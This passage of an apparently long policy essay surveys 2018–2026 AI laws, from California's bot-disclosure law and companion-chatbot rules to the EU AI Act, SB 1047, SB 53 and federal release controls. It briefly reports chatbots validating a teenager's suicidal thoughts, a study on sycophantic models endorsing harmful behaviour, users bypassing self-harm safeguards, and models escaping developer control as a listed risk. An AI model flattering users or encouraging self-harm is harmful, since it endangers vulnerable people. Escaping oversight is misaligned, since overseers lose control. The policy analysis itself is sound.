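The two readings may explain different things. Police support better explains why lawmakers replaced bans with conditions, while lost attention better explains why so few new cities passed bans. On both readings, public attention can help get a ban proposed, but a technology's well-known name does little to keep the ban in force. San Francisco's ban did, however, outlast the strict rules on less famous tools.

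Attention has partly returned because of ICE. Townhall's *This State's Lawmakers Are Pushing a Bill That Would Ban Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that Minnesota legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to ban all state and local government use. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that by August, a New York City bill against face scanning by businesses had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council. The campaign's main target is Madison Square Garden, which used the technology to keep out lawyers who were suing it. If cities pass bans on business use while bans on police use remain stalled, that would be fairly good evidence that police support is the main obstacle.

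## How did chatbot laws move from election bots to AI companions?

During the 2016 presidential election, "chatbot" could mean an automated Twitter account that posted political messages. Two years later, California became the first state to pass a law requiring such bots to identify themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis of the bill, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), cites an Oxford study that found automated pro-Trump accounts had overwhelmed pro-Clinton ones by five to one. It also describes Devumi, a company that had supplied more than 200 million Twitter followers to celebrities, pastors and businesses.

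The first version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) covered any software "designed to mimic or behave like a natural person" well enough to fool a reasonable person. Opponents objected that this was too broad, and the bill's author agreed to narrow it to online accounts. The enacted text defines a bot as an "automated online account" where all or nearly all of the posts or actions are not the work of a person. The law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity and deceive them about what it posts, but only if the aim is to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability.

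The law took effect in July 2019, and there don't appear to be any published cases under it. It sets no penalties of its own. It gives individuals no right to sue, though regulators and plaintiffs could try the state's unfair competition law instead, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, hardly fits any part of the election-bot laws. People who open ChatGPT know it is software, so they aren't being misled about its identity. It answers them in private instead of posting from an account. When a teenager tells it about a bad day, the conversation doesn't involve a purchase or a vote.

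A 2025 bill, AB 410, tried to update the law. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes a version that would have required every autonomous bot that people could mistake for a human to identify itself, whatever its purpose, and would have let the attorney general and local prosecutors seek penalties. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*. AB 410 still addressed deception, but the deaths that led to the next set of laws involved teenagers who probably knew they were talking to software.

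### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after developing a romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His family sued. The company argued that the First Amendment protected it, but in May 2025 a judge rejected that defence and let the case continue under product liability law. The two sides later settled, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

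Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuit over his death alleges that ChatGPT's replies validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Unlike Character.AI, ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that people also use for homework, coding and recipes. *Research Plan* (2026), from the Tennessee state research commission TACIR, cites a RAND study that found about one in eight teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice.

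Neither was the first such death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI, but her family's lawsuit made the news only in September 2025. The public learned about these cases out of order, and legislators could respond only to the ones they had heard of.

The lawsuits could be brought under existing law. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main legal theories: defective design, failure to warn users, negligence, and deceptive marketing. All of these apply to a general-purpose assistant as easily as to a companion app. But a family can sue only after the harm has happened, and has to prove that the chatbot caused it.

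### California's two bills

New York and California both passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect that November. It requires operators to tell users they are communicating with AI and to provide crisis resources to anyone who expresses a desire to self-harm, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 with similar duties and extra protections for minors. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in early 2025, before Raine died, so Raine's death did not prompt the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

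Raine's parents urged California Governor Newsom to sign a stricter bill, AB 1064, Wolffe reports in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using companion chatbots. I think his worry was reasonable. Developers can make a harmful reply much less likely but can rarely rule it out, so a company could foresee that almost any capable chatbot might sometimes produce one. The bill named an application but regulated it by what it could do, which made the bill far stricter than a duty to take reasonable precautions.

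Adam Kovacevich, whose industry group Chamber of Progress receives money from Google and other companies, objected that the bill's definition of a companion would cover almost every AI tool, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Whether he was right depends on what the definition required.

### Is ChatGPT a companion chatbot?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot mostly by what it can do, while AB 1064 defined it by three things it does, all of which had to be present. Washington State's technology agency reproduced AB 1064's definition in a presentation (WaTech, 2025). The table applies both definitions to a general-purpose assistant that a teenager uses as a confidant.

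| Bill | What the chatbot must do or be able to do | Does the assistant qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Give "adaptive, human-like responses" | Yes |
| SB 243 | Be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Probably, since some people already use assistants this way |
| SB 243 | Be able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Probably, at least if it remembers earlier chats |
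| AB 1064 | Remember past conversations and preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep it going | Yes, if its memory is on |
| AB 1064 | Ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" | Unclear, because asking a sad user what happened may just be a reply |
| AB 1064 | Sustain a dialogue about personal matters | Yes |

Kovacevich's complaint seems exaggerated when applied to this version of AB 1064, since a coding tool doesn't normally ask how its user is feeling. The vetoed definition is narrower than the one Newsom signed.

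After AB 1064 was vetoed, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 540* opened its definition in almost the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes the New York and California laws as covering systems that simulate a relationship by asking for and remembering past details. That resembles AB 1064's test, but California's SB 243 doesn't require a chatbot to ask for anything to be covered.

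Sources disagree about whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT. The Assembly committee's analysis says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, and LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reports that the law applies to ChatGPT. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* is less certain, because the answer may depend on subjective judgements about words like "sustained". The committee's reading seems better to me, although a court could disagree. The law exempts customer service bots, workplace tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices, but not assistants that companies market for other purposes.

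If the committee is right, a law about a named application covers a general-purpose model because the law's definition depends on a capability.

#### Which laws would have covered Adam Raine?

None of these companion laws was in force when Raine died. If SB 243 had been in force, OpenAI would probably have needed a protocol to prevent ChatGPT from producing suicide content and to refer him to crisis services. That duty covers users of any age, but the extra protections for minors would have applied only if OpenAI knew his age.

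New York's law is harder to apply, because ChatGPT might not ask the kind of questions that make a chatbot a companion. Laws on therapy chatbots would probably have missed the case too, because a teenager who confides in a homework assistant may be using it like a therapist even though nobody has offered him therapy. Utah and Nevada regulate chatbots for mental health, and Tobey and colleagues describe a California bill, SB 903, that would forbid offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September 2026.

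Texas's new law prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or violence. It applies to any kind of chatbot, so it doesn't have to define what counts as a companion. However, the state has to show that the company intended to encourage the harm, which would be very hard in a case like Raine's.

### What changed in 2026?

The 2025 laws mostly required disclosure and basic safety protocols. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* finds that bills in 2026 covered much more, including age checks, data protection and limits on features that keep people talking.

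Oregon passed SB 1546 in March, and Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found bills with a similar structure in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. These bills differed from Oregon's in three ways that favoured companies:

- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service.
- They limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the law.
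- They set careful conditions for when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Arizona's rules for children, for example, covered only account holders.

The first exemption could mean that a chatbot is covered in its own app but not inside a search engine or social network, even though the underlying model is the same. It could exempt Meta and Google but would do little for ChatGPT. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Their shared wording suggests coordination, though a Chamber of Progress official told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that in September companies were still seeking wording to exempt some of their key products. Once a chatbot law looks likely, companies seem to argue more about what counts as a chatbot than about whether to have a law.

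The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions* also lists Washington, with HB 2225, among the states that advanced such legislation. In June, New York's legislature unanimously passed S 9051, which would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and let the attorney general fine them up to $25,000 per violation. Tech Times reported this under the headline *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), but the bill still needed the governor's signature. The New York bill builds on the language of AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and two children's groups then asked California to copy parts of the New York version.

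#### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, and its advocacy arm had sponsored the 2018 bot law. After the veto, the group tried to go directly to voters with a ballot measure. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes what was apparently the first version, the California Kids AI Safety Act, which the law firm expected to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. The act would have changed the definition of "companion chatbot" and banned such chatbots for children in some cases.

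Early in 2026 Common Sense Media joined with OpenAI on a ballot measure. Child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to OpenAI writing its own rules, and Common Sense Media and OpenAI put it on hold. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10 as part of a package of 13 bills on children's safety online. The statute is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a boy whose death had led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

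Adam's Law amends SB 243. The version before the Assembly in July kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so Adam's Law should cover ChatGPT if SB 243 does. The table compares the main duties. Its entries for Adam's Law as signed draw on Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) and Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026).

| Duty | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
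|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell known minors, and anyone else who might be misled, that the chatbot is AI | Tell children that they are interacting with AI |
| Self-harm | Prevent such content and refer users to crisis services | Have crisis protocols for suicidal ideation and self-harm |
| Age | Extra protections only for users the company knows are minors | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor |
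| Time | Remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours | Limit children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day |
| Checks on the company | Report to the state each year from July 2027 | Assess risks to children and submit to independent audits |

#### Congress and the First Amendment

Congress has also considered restrictions. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. It doesn't appear to have become law. A milder Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would make companies build "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

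The House passed a children's online safety package in late June 2026, but the Senate had different versions of some of the measures, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four of its own proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

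Any of these laws could face a First Amendment challenge, as Axios says many state laws on children's online safety have. Staff of the Assembly committee think chatbot laws are less vulnerable because no human chooses the words a model produces. They cite a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as AI output becomes less connected to human choices. The ruling in the Setzer case supports their view, but it came from one trial judge, and the case settled, so no higher court will review it.

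### Do the duties work?

There is very little direct evidence of the laws' effects. Most of the laws are less than a year old, and companies made changes of their own before the laws took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI said in October that it would bar users under 18. If harm to teenagers falls, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop the laws caused.

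Disclosure is probably the weakest of the duties. It made sense for the election bots of 2018, which worked by fooling people. But research quoted by the Assembly committee suggests that users of companion chatbots are often fully aware they aren't talking to a person and still find the relationship meaningful, so telling them again may not change much.

Self-harm protocols address the danger more directly, but TACIR notes that existing safeguards can fail both on their own and when users deliberately bypass them. Requiring a company to have a protocol therefore doesn't ensure that the protocol is reliable. California's annual reports might eventually help show how often companies refer users to crisis services, but not whether those users got help.

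Age checks are more contested. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that bills borrow ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose favours parental controls and targeted safeguards, but does not measure what chatbot laws have done. Industry groups say a company can't verify ages without invading privacy. Adam's Law lets companies skip the check if they give adults the protections meant for children.

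Private lawsuits may have the most effect on companies. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Illinois's biometric privacy law had large effects because individuals could sue under it, while California's 2018 bot law gives them no such right and has no known cases. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the limits on lawsuits in the 2026 bills matter more than they might seem to.

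The July version of Adam's Law gave the attorney general until January 2028 to write the audit rules, and annual audits would begin 180 days later. The audit reports would stay confidential, although some researchers could get access to the data.

One provision in that version would affect how chatbots behave in general. It would require companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, meaning replies that flatter or agree with the user to keep them engaged, to the point of undermining their judgement. In a 2026 study that the committee cites, Cheng and colleagues found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair a conflict. The study is good evidence that sycophancy is a problem, but it doesn't show that a legal standard based on the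 word "excessively" would fix it.

Like early stalking laws, the new rules protect the best-known victims better than others at risk. Adults get much less protection than children. SB 243's self-harm protocol covers adults, but Adam's Law is for children. The committee's list of chatbot-linked deaths includes a 23-year-old in Texas who had been using ChatGPT.

### Tennessee's felony that became a study

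Tennessee's SB 1493 would have regulated how companies train AI. The original text, Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026), defined AI broadly as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". According to LegiList's *SB 1493*, the bill would have made it a Class A felony, one of the state's most serious crimes, to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or homicide, provide emotional support, act as a companion or simulate a human being. Victims could have sued for $150,000, and a court could have ordered a company to stop operating its AI until it fixed the problem.

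The bill would probably have covered the ordinary training of general-purpose models. Developers train these models to converse naturally and respond helpfully, and a model that does this well will comfort a distressed user. A prosecutor would still have had to prove that the developer knowingly trained the model to offer comfort. But a company that had tested and improved its model's replies to suicidal users would have struggled to deny that, so the bill might have punished the safety work that later laws require.

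None of this became law. On April 23, 2026, the Senate replaced the felony with an advisory council, and the House replaced that with a study by TACIR. The Senate agreed to the House version 26 to 4, and the governor signed it on May 22, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. The study is due by January 31, 2027. LegiList correctly marks the bill as enacted, but its summary begins with the abandoned felony, so readers could easily conclude that Tennessee made it a crime to train a friendly chatbot.

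Two broader chatbot bills in Tennessee also failed to produce rules. One would have kept minors away from chatbots that could manipulate users into harming themselves, but legislators turned it into another study. The other, which would have required developers to write safety plans and report incidents, didn't pass. According to TACIR, the only chatbot bill to impose a rule that session prohibits chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals. That rule was easier to draft because the state already licenses those professionals.

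## Have laws reached general-purpose models at all?

The European Union regulates general-purpose models more broadly than any American state does, but the first draft of its AI Act, which the European Commission published in April 2021, barely mentioned them. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It prohibited a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. A model with no particular purpose didn't fit this scheme. The explanatory text said suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate with the companies building products from them, but the draft had no separate rules for those suppliers.

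### How did general-purpose models get into the AI Act?

The Council, where the national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament both had to agree on the law. The treatment of general-purpose AI changed several times in their texts.

| Date | Step | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 29, 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Mentions "general purpose AI systems", but says that supplying one doesn't by itself bring a company under the Act |
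| May 2022 | Council draft under France | Applies some high-risk duties if customers might put the system to a high-risk use |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 6, 2022 | Council's formal position | Keeps such duties, but leaves the Commission to decide later how they apply |
| June 14, 2023 | Parliament's position | Puts duties directly on developers of "foundation models", whatever the use |
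| December 2023 | Political agreement | Creates a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |

EU governments raised the issue of general-purpose AI a year and a day before ChatGPT came out, and national ambassadors had also approved the December 2022 text before ChatGPT's release. Specialists knew about GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had urged the EU in 2021 to cover systems like it. Most voters had never heard of any of this, so a vivid public example can't explain how general-purpose AI got onto the agenda.

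ChatGPT better explains why the rules became stronger. Under the Council's texts, duties still depended on how customers might use a system, whereas Parliament's text attached them to the model itself. But models also improved a lot between 2021 and 2023, so legislators had reasons besides ChatGPT's publicity to want stronger rules.

The model rules were nearly dropped. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risks lie in how people apply AI, and that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany had a commercial reason to argue this, because they were home to Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's best-known model developers. The argument was also a serious one, and the governor of California made a version of it the following year.

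### What does the EU require?

The final Act, in force since August 2024, defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", without listing the tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

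The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

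Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, for example because very many businesses use them. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

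These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until August 2, 2026 (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Amendments that the Council adopted in June 2026 did not change those dates. They did postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the delay runs until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The EU can therefore enforce its rules on general-purpose models before many of its rules on specific uses, such as hiring, take effect, which is nearly the opposite of what American states have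 done.

The same amendments ban nudification tools in the EU from December 2, 2026. So European legislators still acted quickly against a notorious use, but they didn't have to choose between that and regulating models.

The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power under the Act to supervise products that companies build on their own models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One regulator therefore supervises both a chatbot like ChatGPT and its underlying model, which should make it harder for the company to blame one for a failure in the other.

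### Why did California's governor veto SB 1047?

The first serious American attempt to regulate general-purpose models was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, an annual outside audit, and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

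The bill defined critical harm mostly through recognisable disasters, such as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if they did damage on the same scale, and other harms of comparable severity.

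Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, the same month he signed California's election deepfake law. His veto message made two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The second was that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model for sensitive decisions.

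These objections imply different changes to the law. It should cover more models if small ones are dangerous, and impose fewer requirements on the models it covers if most uses of large ones are harmless. Both criticisms can be true of the same threshold, but no change to the number would resolve both. Newsom did accept in his message that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

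### Should the law regulate uses or capabilities?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make the fullest case for regulating uses. A single model can help screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and fix code. Screening raises concerns about discrimination, children's stories about age-appropriate content, contracts about invented facts and client confidentiality, and code about security flaws. These uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as how much computation went into it, so a rule on the model must rely mostly on properties that don't indicate the specific harm. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

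Critics also argue that general-purpose models are hard to test before release. An evaluator can test software that predicts whether borrowers will repay by comparing its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its effects also depend on how customers adapt it, what instructions they give it, and who checks the output. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, when much of this is still unknown. LawAI compares AI models to electric motors, whose safety depends on what someone builds with them.

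Rules that name a technique also encourage companies to switch to another. The EU's rules on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, which moves genes between organisms. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky. An AI developer could similarly stay below a threshold on training computation by using more computation when the model answers questions.

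Defenders of frontier laws start from what a developer can do that nobody else can. Anderljung and colleagues set out the basic argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. They gave three reasons why rules on use come too late for some dangers:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know about them when it starts training.
- It is hard to stop people from misusing a model once they have access to it.
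- Capabilities spread, because other people can steal, copy or reproduce a model.

A hospital or bank that licenses a model usually can't retrain it or protect the developer's servers from thieves, and it has no access to models that the developer uses only internally. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue for using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. A regulator can apply that filter before anyone has found a dangerous capability, or even before training ends. The complaint that large models may be harmless is answered by the closer examination, which can show whether they are, but the filter still misses small models that are dangerous.

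The two sides partly agree. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions: rules on uses would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think some such rules are needed because of the risk of catastrophic harm. They also suggest that a filter in image generators might be justified to prevent sexual deepfakes of real people, although people have bypassed existing filters.

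There is still disagreement about who should be responsible for more ordinary harms. Regulating uses seems better for discrimination in hiring, because the employer decides which applicants the model evaluates and how to use its recommendations. But if a fault appears wherever the model is used, regulating the developer seems better. A model that flatters users into bad decisions may do so in a tutoring app, a companion app and a search engine, and none of the companies behind those products may be able to fix it.

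### What did the states enact after the veto?

Newsom asked a group of academics to propose a different approach. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, outside checks, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used those ideas in SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also put its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it depends on company size even more than SB 1047 did. Both of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 therefore apply to SB 53 as well. The main change is that SB 53 neither bans the release of a dangerous model nor requires a shutdown mechanism. This suggests that the severity of SB 1047's duties mattered more to the veto than its focus on large models, though Newsom may have had other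 reasons that he didn't state.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar softening. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and they enacted the amendments in 2026, according to Orrick. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. (Latham & Watkins gives July 7, but Dougherty reported from the ceremony on the 6th.)

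| Law | Severity threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Safety plan, shutdown mechanism, annual audits, no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
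| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Closely matches SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely matches SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, annual independent audits from 2028 |

The three enacted laws rely on companies to set their own standards. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk, and then follow it. SB 53 doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much. A company with a vague framework could comply easily, though the public could see that it was vague.

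SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A law on deepfakes or companion chatbots would not cover this use, because an unreleased model has no customers. SB 53 protects employees from being fired for reporting serious dangers.

Illinois's audits bring back part of SB 1047. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An audit could catch a company ignoring its own framework, but following a framework doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that California and New York have no equivalent audits.

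The state penalties are small. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's 3% rule, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million. The state laws may still affect companies through bad publicity or customers who want proof of compliance. Lawmakers told Dougherty that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

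### What do these laws leave out?

Although a model's size triggers the state laws, a short list of dangers determines what companies have to look for. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
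- escaping the control of its developer or user

The EU's list is similar but longer. The European Commission's examples of large-scale risks are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Legislators have therefore regulated general-purpose models partly by naming things a model might do. Most people can picture a bioweapon or a rogue AI, even though no real victim has made either one famous. This supports a modified version of the naming explanation, in which an imagined disaster can partly substitute for an actual case. Alternatively, lawmakers may have chosen extreme harms to reassure companies that the laws would not affect ordinary products.

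Either way, the American laws miss a lot:

- **Single deaths.** Adam Raine's death, however closely a court connects it to ChatGPT, is far below a threshold of 50 people.
- **Losses spread over many victims.** A voice-cloning scheme that took $5,000 from each of 300,000 families would cost $1.5 billion. But a court might treat this as many incidents, and people would probably be directing the scheme.
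- **Attacks with a person in charge.** SB 53's cyber category requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who uses a model to find weaknesses and then decides what to attack probably falls outside it.
- **Smaller models and smaller companies.** Specialised biology models usually need far less computation than 10^26 operations. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing avoids the heaviest duties even if its model is above the threshold.
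- **Harms that aren't deaths, injuries or property damage.** Discrimination, invasion of privacy and job losses don't count towards the threshold, however many people they affect.

Other laws cover some of these cases. Fraud and hacking are crimes, and Raine's family could sue. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, although legislators have since cut it back. The EU's rules also reach further than the states' because documentation and copyright duties apply even to general-purpose models that pose no catastrophic risk. But those duties mainly produce information, and they don't require the provider of a less capable model to prevent privacy violations or fraud by its users.

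### How has the federal government controlled model releases?

In June 2026 the federal government began restricting individual models, although Congress had passed no law on them. The immediate cause was concern about cybersecurity. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that a model called Mythos was very good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but said there was "some truth" to the concern.

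Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

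This rule is based more directly on capability than any of the state laws, which use training compute as a stand-in. It should cover a small model that is exceptionally good at hacking. It would also cover a model that is dangerous because human hackers could use it, which SB 53's definition probably doesn't. But the rule addresses only one kind of danger, and because the test is classified, outsiders can't easily judge whether the threshold is sensible.

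Within two weeks of the order, cooperation no longer looked voluntary. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply. On June 26 the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI said the same day that it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI thought Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, a judgement the state laws would largely have left to the company.

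Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't already pose. He works for an AI security company, so he has a stake in the industry, but the government has not published evidence that would settle the question. Fable stayed offline even after the government partly released Mythos, the more powerful model. That is hard to explain if the aim was to restrict the most dangerous capabilities first.

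The legal basis is also doubtful. The government appears to have relied on export controls, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this a "strained fit". The administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export control list. According to Just Security, a mandatory permit system would need either a new law or existing authority that the June order doesn't cite.

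The administration finalised its framework for reviewing models in August but still hadn't published it in mid-October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Critics with different politics have reached similar conclusions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the June order as involuntary pre-approval.

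Babwah Brennen points out that the administration opposed state regulation of frontier models but has imposed stricter controls on some of them than any state has. A state that receives a worrying safety framework can publicise it or investigate, while the federal government got a model taken offline within days of its launch. But officials can rewrite the federal framework in private, so it protects companies and the public much less than a statute would. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that there was "No law. No process. No oversight."

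Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had their own draft bill, which would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If it passed, the United States would have a statutory power over releases that even SB 1047 didn't include, but the override might end Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

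## Is salience the cause, or do other explanations fit better?

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination. Two years later, before the law had taken effect, the state replaced it with a much weaker one. The original law's failure to survive or spread suggests that a familiar name and known victims are not enough to produce lasting rules.

### How did Colorado's AI Act rise and fall?

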